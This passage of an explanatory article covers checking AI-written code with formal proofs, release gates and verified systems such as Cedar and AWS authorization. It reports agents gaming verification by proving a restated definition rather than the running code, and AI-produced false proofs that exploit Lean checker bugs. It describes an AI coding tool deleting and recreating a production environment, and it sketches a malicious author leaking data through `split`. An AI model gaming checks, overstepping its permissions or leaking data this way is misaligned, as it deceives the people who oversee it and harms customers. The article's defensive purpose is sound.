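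A more serious case appeared during the benchmark's development. In a project that finds shortest paths, an agent wrote proofs about a definition that restated the specification, but the program ran a separate, ordinary algorithm. Comparing outputs revealed nothing wrong, because that algorithm matched the reference program on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proofs provided no evidence about the code that was running. *Vero* now rejects any submission that separates the proved definition from the running code in this way.

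### What to do before accepting a proof

A team can treat everything the model submits as untrusted and accept it only after six steps:

| Step | What it rejects | Example with `split` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the specification where the model can't edit it | A weakened specification | The clause about the sum has gone |
| 2. Copy only the permitted parts of the model's work into a clean project | Changes to anything else | `Sum` has a new definition |
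| 3. Reject newly added escape hatches | Proofs that assume what they should establish | The proof assumes the lemma about `Sum` |
| 4. Allow only standard axioms | Unfinished proofs and proofs with extra assumptions | A Lean version leaves the lemma blank |
| 5. Rebuild the project and recheck the proof independently | Successes that the team can't reproduce | The model reports success, but the team's verifier finds an error |
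| 6. Have a person review anything that changes what the specification's words mean | Valid proofs of the wrong claim | A new type for `total` rules out refunds |

*Vero* carries out the first two steps by marking the places where an agent may write. Its grader inserts only the text from those places into a fresh copy of the project, so any other change is discarded. *TLA-Verus* instead compares the submission with the original task. The conditions, definitions and executable code must be identical, and the model may only add to them.

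An *escape hatch* is a feature that lets an author assume a fact instead of proving it. Verifiers need escape hatches because some facts, such as how a piece of hardware behaves, lie outside the code. *TLA-Verus* allows escape hatches that were already in the task and rejects new ones. *Vero* handles axioms similarly, but the people who prepare a project can approve an extra axiom, and the published benchmark records the exception. A company could also approve and record exceptions, as long as the model can't edit the list of them.

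The fifth step works only if the model can't approve its own work. Agents often have wide permissions on the machine they use, so Strelbytska and colleagues give separate accounts to the prover, a reviewer and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper. The prover is a model that writes proofs on a working branch of the project. The reviewer, a second model session with no memory of the first, comments on the proofs. Only the gatekeeper can move work into the main branch, and it does so only if the work has passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer has accepted it.

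The gatekeeper records every decision in a signed log that the prover can read but not change. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a deleted entry would be detectable. The team should also keep the verifier at a fixed version. Every task in these researchers' collection fails to compile with a later release of Verus than the one they used, regardless of the proof.

The project needed this process because it produced 3,094 proofs from one set of 5,160 translated tasks, more than people could have reviewed by hand. In a smaller comparison, a typical proof cost about $2.

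### Why the last step needs a person

The first five steps establish that a proof is valid and that it proves the approved statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. *Vero* screens new definitions with fixed rules and, where those leave doubt, a model's judgement. That is reasonable for a benchmark with 344 runs, but a company releasing one important function can have a person read the definitions.

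One of the *TLA-Verus* runs shows why. The task was to prove that a protocol for choosing a leader among a group of computers never lets two of them lead in the same election term. The prover claimed that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample with three computers. The reviewer retraced it and found that the first step was impossible, because the design required a set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The prover then proved the property in one more round.

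The proof was valid, but only because of mistakes in the design. In any group of two or more computers, none could ever become a candidate, so two could never lead. A protocol that never elects anyone could therefore pass every mechanical check. The prover and reviewer did find the problem in this case, but someone still had to decide what the design should have been.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) measured how often a checked proof establishes what it appears to establish. The tool looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so that people can repair the tasks before the contradiction can lead an agent to cheat. One model session writes a Lean specification from the description without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. The tool then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both.

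With GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced such proofs for 51.1% of tasks that the researchers had deliberately made contradictory. Lean's kernel can check each proof without trusting the model, but it can't check the translations. The researchers audited 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 to be faithful to the original task, though all 60 were formally valid.

### From code to powerful AI

Some researchers hope to use the same approach with AI systems far more capable than today's. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs could make a powerful AI's output safe to use even if nobody trusts the AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues made a related argument in 2024. Biyani and Dvijotham summarise it as a case for AI systems whose safety rests on quantitative guarantees that others can check. The approach is attractive because the checker doesn't have to be as clever as the AI that wrote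 the proof.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A neural network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling a drug without them is. Tegmark supervised Tan's thesis, so some of the evidence that models exploit weak specifications comes from his group.

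Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what an AI system's actions will do. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get models and starting data accurate enough to support strong guarantees. A proof that a program tells an insulin pump to deliver two units doesn't prove that the pump delivers them, or that two units is the right dose for the patient. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he likes formal verification as one approach among several but thinks that many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

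Dickson's objection matters little for a proof about `split` or a compression library, because their requirements concern whole numbers and bytes, which follow complete and known rules. The more a program's purpose depends on the physical world, the more the objection matters, because a proof can cover the program's calculations and commands but not their physical effects.

The larger claim only partly applies to ordinary software. A checked proof can make one function from an untrusted model safe to use, but only in the respects the specification covers. The proof doesn't cover anything else the model did while writing the function, such as changing another file.

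An untrusted author also makes gaps in the specification more dangerous. The postcondition for `split` accepts any choice of who pays the extra cent, which is harmless if the author doesn't care. An author with something to gain could make the same customer pay every time, and the proof would still be valid. A team that doesn't trust the author should therefore settle such choices in the specification, even if it would normally leave them to the programmer.

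## What a valid proof leaves uncovered

The released program can still go wrong after the team has settled who pays the extra cent, tested the specification and rechecked the proof. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program, but the computer runs compiled code on top of libraries and an operating system. That code can also have effects that the postcondition doesn't cover.

### Proofs about a model of the code

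A check in TLA+ covers a model of a design, so a property it verifies may not hold in the program. Raft, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the order of events, has a published TLA+ specification, but *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, describes bugs in programs that implement Raft. Antithesis sells testing, but it accepts that these programs would have had far more bugs if they had been written without a specification.

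Language models can write a TLA+ description of a program from its source code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions match the programs, using eleven real systems, from a lock of about 200 lines to the 5,360-line leader election in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. It checks each description's syntax, whether the TLC model checker can run it, whether it matches recorded runs of the real program (*conformance*), and whether the required invariants hold.

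The best result for Etcd, a data store that uses Raft, came from Claude Sonnet 4 working with a code-translation tool. Its description of Etcd satisfied 92% of the invariants but matched only 15% of the program's actions. An engineer who looked only at the invariants would have thought Etcd nearly correct, even though the description was too inaccurate to support that conclusion.

The benchmark's developers later repeated the test with newer models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* reports that the models scored near 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. They did well on simple locks and badly on distributed systems. Some months earlier, the developers had asked Claude to describe Etcd, and it produced the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd.

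Claude Sonnet made two mistakes when describing ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes in numbered rounds. The real program keeps only each server's latest vote, but one of the mistakes was to keep them all. If server 3 votes for server 1 and then switches to server 2, Sonnet's description counts both votes. In a group of three servers, where two votes are a majority, the withdrawn vote could elect server 1.

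The other mistake was that servers in Sonnet's description ignored messages from a later round. A server in round 1 could therefore never react to a message from round 2, although this happens in every election. In the real program, the server first moves to the later round and then processes the message.

For a safety check, states missing from the description of the code are worse than extra ones. An extra state may cause a false alarm, which an engineer can investigate, but a model checker can't find a fault in a state that the description never reaches.

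These scores are for language models given little help. The developers report that coding agents, which can explore a whole project, are already good at this work, and that their own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and invariants. Since the developers also designed the test, an independent trial would be more convincing.

### Tying the model to the code

One remedy is to translate the code into the prover's language with a tool instead of describing it by hand. Hax, for example, translates part of Rust into F*, a language for writing proofs. The translator then has to be correct too. *The Verification Facade* (2026), by the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software, claims that Hax has structural gaps.

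Another remedy is a *refinement* proof, which shows that every step of the program corresponds to something the model allows. An engineer defines a function α that turns each state of the program into a state of the model, and proves that the program starts in a state the model allows. For every step of the program from state s to state s′, the engineer then proves that

α(s) → α(s′) is a step of the model, or α(s) = α(s′)

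In the shop's inventory program, α might return only the stock count. Writing a log entry leaves the count unchanged. Selling an item lowers it by one, which the model allows only when the count is above zero. If every step passes, the program's stock can never fall below zero either.

Running the program and comparing its behavior with the model's takes less work. *SysMoBench* cuts each recorded run into pieces, each containing an action and the states before and after it. TLC then checks whether the model can make the same change. In the ZooKeeper example, the recording would show server 3's new vote replacing its old one. The model Sonnet wrote can't make that change, so the action fails the check.

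This comparison covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one test, the developers had no result for one of the lock's operations because no run had used it. Adding a system also takes work, mostly to make it record its actions. Adding Etcd took one researcher four days.

### A buffer overflow beneath verified code

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the running program. It usually includes the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware.

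kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fault in this base, found in April 2026. The blogger had Claude attack the version of zlib that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem, that decompression restores the original, covers all data under 1 GB at every compression level. Other proofs covered parts of the compression method and its checksums. Nobody had proved anything about the code that reads ZIP archives. The proofs also assumed that Lean's *runtime* was correct. This is the C++ code that manages memory and reads files for compiled Lean programs. The theorem itself covers only data that the program has compressed, so it doesn't determine what happens when someone supplies a damaged or malicious file.

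The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that they wouldn't lead Claude to give up on the code as already verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one bug in the runtime and another in the archive reader.

When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the Lean 4 runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. The sum is a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever lies beyond. This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in binary search. When the blogger wrote about it, it affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

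The archive reader used the size written in a ZIP file's header without comparing it with the file's actual size. The header of a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash. If the header listed the largest possible size, it triggered the runtime overflow instead. A simple size check in the unverified reader would have prevented the crash and blocked this way of reaching the runtime bug.

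### Invalid proofs that Lean accepted

Proof checkers have bugs too. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. The bug didn't affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors.

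A second bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 28 July, did affect comparator. The kernel skipped a check on certain complicated data types. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the developers' account, Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that Gordon's halving-and-tripling loop always reaches 1. The proof was invalid because it exploited the bug. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report with a smaller example.

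The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, so running it too would have exposed a proof that relied on this bug alone. But nanoda had a different bug, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. A second checker makes cheating much harder but not impossible.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel, in a function that splits strings. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have fixed it in a test version of the next release.

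An honest author is unlikely to run into any of these bugs. They matter more when a model is under pressure to produce a proof, because models can now find such bugs themselves.

### Bugs in systems with proofs

The most careful study of this question is older. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

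- 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk
- 2 in specifications
- 3 in the verification tools

They found none in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly.

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One lost data because Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps left nothing to restore. Another let a client insert extra commands into a request by including spaces and line breaks.

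One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build program report success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The solver crashed because its package contained incompatible libraries, but the build program read only the verifier's first message and missed the second, which reported the crash. A team can guard against this by regularly giving its verifier a false claim and confirming that it reports an error.

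The developers confirmed the problems but disputed whether one of them was a bug. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice, although the program prevented this. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug, while the developers said they had known about it and had never meant to promise more.

Compilers show a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, it exposed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has been proved correct.

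Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. One made CompCert treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison. Two more failures occurred because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on one number, but the next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code. Csmith also found a few crashes. It found no bugs in the part of CompCert that optimises programs, even after about six years of processor time, although it found bugs in that part of every other compiler it tested.

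CompCert's advantage may have narrowed since then. In a later test, Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.1 and two ordinary compilers, GCC and Clang, and found no bugs in any of them. By then, GCC and Clang's developers had fixed most of the bugs Csmith had found, which suggests that years of heavy testing can also make a compiler very reliable, at least on programs like these.

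### A dispute over verified cryptography

A heated recent argument concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, the firm that criticised Hax.

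Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in February, after the first reports, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified parts had stayed free of them. His main example was HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but bugs in the C code were more common. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

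Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). One of its examples is a rounding mistake in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. One step multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, the formula should add half the divisor before dividing:

⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

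The specification added 1664, which is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329 but wrong for this one. With x = 0 and d = 1, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832. The program used the correct formula. Nobody noticed the disagreement because the build configured the verifier to accept the relevant proof without checking it.

In another example, a lemma stated that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into a single bit. Its proof was in a group of slow proofs that the build skipped by default. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the slow proofs.

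The documentation listed these proofs as complete, but they were missing, so they are not examples of valid proofs that turned out to be useless. A real attempt to check them would probably have exposed the mistakes. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the company's security notices.

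### How many bugs lay in the proved code

| System | Faults | Broke a property with a checked proof | In specifications or proofs | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 16 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| CompCert in 2011, without the crashes | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| zlib in Lean | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

None of these 39 faults made a program violate a property that someone had properly proved. That is partly true by definition, since a valid proof rules out such violations as long as the trusted base is sound. The better evidence for proof is that people searched hard and found few bugs in the verified parts, while comparable unverified code had many. Fonseca and colleagues found protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for each of four widely used distributed systems without proofs.

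The best argument against relying on proof comes from the same reports: only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, while 390 were in storage and management tools. Even a perfect proof of every protocol would have prevented only about 2% of the bugs. The verified systems were much smaller and had few users, so the two sets of counts aren't directly comparable. Still, a team that proves one important function correct should expect most of its bugs to come from elsewhere.

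A proof makes those bugs easier to look for. In the three research systems, the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

### Effects outside the postcondition

Consider this version of `split`:

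```python
def split(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
    send_to_server(total, n)
    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

A version of `split` that returns the right shares satisfies the postcondition even if it also calls `send_to_server` to report how much each group spent to an outside server. The rule that `split` must change nothing else would catch this only if the verifier treats sending a message as a change. A verifier usually has only the contract for an outside function like `send_to_server`, so if that contract doesn't mention the network, the proof still succeeds.

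The simplest defence is to restrict what the function may call. `split` needs only arithmetic and lists, so a team can reject any version that uses the network, files or other outside services. The team can also run the code in a process without network access, which blocks network calls even if the verifier's description of the outside world is wrong.

A program's running time can reveal secret information that the program never outputs. If a program compares a password with a guess one letter at a time and stops at the first difference, a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The function always returns the right answer, so it satisfies an ordinary postcondition despite the leak.

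Cryptographers avoid the problem by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. But Bhargavan warns that a compiler may add branches that depend on the secret, and Cryspen doesn't prove that its compiled programs are safe from this. Some tools can check the low-level code for certain kinds of leak.

The general property is called *noninterference*. Let p be the public input, let s₁ and s₂ be any two secrets, and let seen(p, s) be everything an outsider can observe when the program runs with p and s. Noninterference requires that

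seen(p, s₁) = seen(p, s₂)

If the bill's total is secret, the version of `split` that reports it violates this property, because the outsider sees a different message for each total. Like the refund rule, this property compares two runs, so a postcondition about one run can't express it. The property covers timing only if someone includes the running time in what the outsider sees. It can also be too strict, since a password check has to reveal whether the guess was right.

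Limiting a program's memory use is often easier than proving things about it. The precondition for `split` allows n to be 10 billion, and in Python a list that long needs about 80 GB. Someone who could choose n could crash the service with one request. An upper limit on n in the specification prevents this, and a memory limit on the process protects the rest of the machine. Verdi had a similar bug in code generated from a verified function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. Tests by Fonseca and colleagues missed this bug, and a fix would have required reasoning about memory in the proof.

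Permissions help less with concurrency. In the shop's inventory program, both customers' requests are allowed to change the stock, so the team has to specify that checking and subtracting happen as one step. None of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied ran several threads at once, so their good record isn't evidence about this kind of program.

Permissions also can't stop a leak through the function's proper output. If the postcondition lets any of three people pay the extra cent, a malicious version of `split` could leak information about another customer's account through that choice, a little with each bill. Blocking the network wouldn't prevent this, because the information is in the shares themselves. This is another reason to specify who pays the extra cent.

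## Running the checks at release and after deployment

Specifications, tests and proofs protect customers only if every change must pass them before it runs. A *release gate* is the set of checks a change must pass before it may run in production. The reported causes of Amazon's recent outages had more to do with how changes reached production than with mistakes inside a function.

### Amazon's outages

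In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their costs stopped working in one of the company's 39 regions. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. Both accounts could be true, since a tool needs permission to delete an environment. Amazon then required peer review for production access.

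*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents at Amazon's shop in one week in March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026).

NDTV gives details from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was partly responsible. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, which followed a change deployed without formal documentation and approval.

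AI's role is disputed. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The deleted reference leaves some doubt, but none of these reports identifies AI-written code that caused an outage.

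Accounts of the new approval rules conflict too. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, which requires two reviewers, documentation in an approval tool and automated checks against the company's reliability rules. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true if the programme's rules apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

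Proofs of individual functions would probably not have prevented these outages, because the reported causes were loose permissions, outdated advice and a skipped approval. A rule limited to AI-written code would also not have covered the engineer who followed the wiki's advice, because Amazon says that incident involved no AI-written code.

### A release gate in six steps

The gate below is a proposal, not any company's actual procedure. The "owner" is the person responsible for the system.

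| Step | What blocks the release | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the change by the harm a fault could do | The change has no class | The owner may lower the class, giving a written reason |
| 2. Have a person approve any change to a specification | Whoever is responsible for the requirement hasn't approved it | Nobody |
| 3. Run the cheap checks | A test or property fails | A reviewer, but only by showing that the test itself is wrong |
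| 4. Run the proof or model check if the class demands it | The check finds a fault, or the proof is missing or invalid | Nobody if there is a fault; the owner, for a fixed period, if a proof merely ran out of time |
| 5. Release to a small share of traffic | Errors or failed run-time checks increase | The owner, after someone has explained the increase |
| 6. Keep a way back | Nobody has tried returning to the old version | A senior manager, if the change can't be reversed |

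Classifying changes by harm avoids arguments about whether a change was "AI-assisted". A script can assign the class from the files a change touches, using the highest class that applies, as long as the model can't edit the script. Permissions and settings need classes too, because the December interruption came from a misconfigured role. The following three classes are only an illustration:

| Class | Example | Checks before release |
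|---|---|---|
| Low | The layout of the page that shows each share | Ordinary tests and one reviewer |
| Medium | A monthly report of what each customer spent | The same, plus property-based tests |
| High | `split`, or the function that charges accounts | The same, plus a second reviewer and a proof, with a model check if requests can overlap |

Every later check depends on the specification, so nobody may overrule the second step. If a change alters both `split` and its postcondition, the reviewer should read the new postcondition before seeing the code.

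The quick checks run before the proof so that nobody spends hours trying to prove code correct when a test would reject it. A failing test may be wrong, like the one that expected 999 cents, so a reviewer should compare the test with the requirement. The model that wrote the code shouldn't be able to edit the test.

At the fourth step, the team itself rebuilds and rechecks the proof, as it would for any untrusted author. A check that runs out of time is less serious than one that finds a fault. For example, if the check runs out of time on an urgent security repair, the owner might release the repair based on its tests and set a deadline for finishing the proof.

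Releasing to a small share of traffic limits the damage from a fault but is a poor way to find a rare one. Suppose an app splits 100,000 bills a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. If a fault affects one bill in 10,000, it will probably not appear in the first day's 1,000 bills, just as it would probably not appear in 1,000 random tests. By the rule of three, the team would need about 30,000 correct bills in a row, which would take 30 days, to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 10,000. The team would also need a way to recognise a wrong bill, and the postcondition provides one if it runs on every call.

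The team should test switching back to the old version before the small release begins. The new version must also store its data in a form the old version can read. Restoring the old code doesn't refund customers who were overcharged, so the app should record which version calculated each bill.

### Cedar: a proved model beside the production code

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team behind Amazon's access-control language Cedar wrote a readable model of it in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule permitting it. The team wrote the production code separately in Rust, and Amazon ships that code without proving it correct. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust.

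The team could have compiled the Lean model and released that, but few programmers know Lean, and the compiled code would have been hard to debug. In 2024, tools for verifying Rust code directly could not handle enough of the language. The team therefore runs the model and the Rust code on millions of generated inputs and looks for differences in their results, spending six hours a day on each test program. It also saves some of the inputs as tests for new code, so developers can catch some bugs without waiting for the daily run. Checking all the proofs and compiling the models takes about three minutes.

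Attempts to prove the Lean model correct exposed 4 bugs in the *validator*, which checks access rules for errors before anyone uses them. Testing found another 21, 10 by comparing the model with the Rust code and 11 through property-based tests. In one disagreement, the two versions measured the length of text differently, because a character can take more than one byte. The developers dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users. The Lean model was sometimes wrong, as when it rejected a valid internet address, so someone still has to decide which version is right when the two disagree.

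Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators almost never produced, three appeared only on malformed inputs that the generators weren't built to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the rare inputs made the validator run forever. The team found that bug only when trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

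Generated inputs can look varied and still test very little. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in Cedar's generated rules were just `true` or `false`. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, give the example of a generator that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 until a coin toss tells it to stop. It produces the number n with probability

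1 / 2ⁿ⁺¹

The generator can produce any number, but the chance of one above 30 is about one in two billion. If a test of `split` chose the number of people this way, it would almost never try a party of 40. Ng and colleagues built Basalt, a Lean library in which developers can prove how often a generator produces a certain kind of input. They used it to make new generators for Cedar.

### Replacing a working engine with a proved one

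*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Amazon team built a new version of the engine that decides whether to allow each request to AWS. More than 200 services call the engine, about a billion times a second in total. Over four years, the team wrote the new version in Dafny, proved that it met a specification, and translated it into Java that engineers could review without knowing Dafny. Testing and validation took about a third of the effort.

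The old engine had no formal specification, so the team reconstructed one from its code and documentation. They compared an early version of the specification with the old engine on generated requests and found 13 differences, long before the proofs gave useful feedback. The team also proved 52 properties that it expected the specification to have.

During 2023, the team ran the new engine as a *shadow*, which processed real requests alongside the old engine while customers received only the old engine's answers. The team began by comparing 0.1% of samples and raised this to 100% as disagreements became rarer. Over eight versions, the team found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools.

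One mismatch arose because the specification left out milliseconds. Suppose a rule allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds past noon. The old engine refuses it, but an engine that ignores fractions of a second treats both times as noon and allows it.

The last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, about 12 days of AWS's full traffic. By the rule of three, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about one every four days at a billion requests a second. When the new engine took over in 2024, the team kept the old one running as a shadow for a month, found no differences and switched it off. The team reports that the launch caused no incidents and that the new engine is three times as fast.

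Few companies could copy this test at the same scale. A service with a million requests a day would need about 2.7 million years to make as many comparisons, so it would have to rely more on generated inputs. The method also depends on the old behaviour being what people want. If a team replaced the faulty `split`, the two versions would give different results for every bill with a remainder, and the old result would be wrong each time.

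### When unproved code calls proved code

The proof of `split` assumes that n is at least 1 and total is not negative. A verifier can check this for calls from other proved code, but not for a number that someone types into a web form. The team can put a small checking function between the two:

```python
def split_from_form(total, n):
    if total < 0 or not 1 <= n <= 1000:
        raise ValueError("Enter a valid bill and 1 to 1,000 people")
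    return split(total, n)
```

The limit of 1,000 stops anyone from requesting an enormous list. Keeping the check outside `split` also follows Meyer's advice that a function should not test its own precondition.

If someone asks to split 1000 cents among no people, the app should reject the request, charge nobody and explain what to correct. It shouldn't guess that 0 meant 1, because one customer would then pay the whole bill. It also shouldn't shut down the whole service, because anyone could then cause an outage by typing 0. The app should record these failures, since a sudden rise after a release probably means the new version of the form is faulty.

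A failed postcondition is more serious than a failed precondition. If `split` receives valid inputs and its shares don't add up to the total, then the running code differs from the proved code or something in the trusted base is wrong. The team should return to the old version at once and keep the inputs for investigation.

Continuing after an error can be unsafe even when it looks harmless. Cedar ignores any access rule that causes a type error while it runs, such as a rule that refers to `pwner` instead of `owner`. Ignoring a rule meant to permit a request can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring one meant to forbid a request could let it through. Cedar's validator can catch such errors beforehand, and the Cedar team has proved in Lean that a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error. The proof covers only requests that match the declared data format, so this match is another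 precondition to check.

Proved code also calls unproved code. Chakarov and colleagues wrote 1,557 lines of Dafny to describe parts of Java's standard library, and the verifier accepted these descriptions without proof. A team can test such assumptions by running them as checks. Ochem notes that SPARK allows this, since the assertions used in a proof can also run during testing.

### Rerunning proofs after each change

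The team has to rerun the proof whenever it changes the code, the specification or the verifier. The proof may fail even if the code is still correct. Chakarov and colleagues found that most changes to their code or tools broke at least one proof, delaying deployment by as much as 14 days.

They dealt with this partly by running every proof in the same cloud environment, where many could run at once. That reduced checking time from 30 minutes to less than 10. They also looked for fragile proofs by running the solver several times with different random seeds and calculating

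fragility = standard deviation of the cost / average cost

If three runs take 90, 100 and 110 units of work, the proof is fairly stable. If they take 20, 50 and 230, the average is the same, but a small change could easily push the proof past its limit. The team's system blocks changes that would make proofs much more fragile. Rewriting the worst proofs to rely less on the solver's search reduced the number of fragile checks from 41 to 4. In one part of the program, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

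Ochem's seven-year-old proof of a library no longer passed with the latest prover. He gave the library to an AI agent, which repaired the proof in about an hour with a few high-level hints. The agent then simplified the proof enough to reduce the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This is one example from a company that sells the prover, and the old code already contained much of the reasoning the agent needed.

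When only the verifier has changed, a failed proof is a reason to delay the verifier upgrade, but not to withdraw the running code. The team can keep using the old verifier while an agent repairs the proof under the same restrictions that apply to a new proof.

Some agents also choose what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated GitHub workflow in which agents study a project's code, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human work. On three existing projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

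The bugs are better evidence of the workflow's value than the number of theorems, because the agents also chose what the theorems would say, and even a theorem about a weak specification raises the count. A team using such agents should treat each new specification as a draft and send it through the gate's second step.
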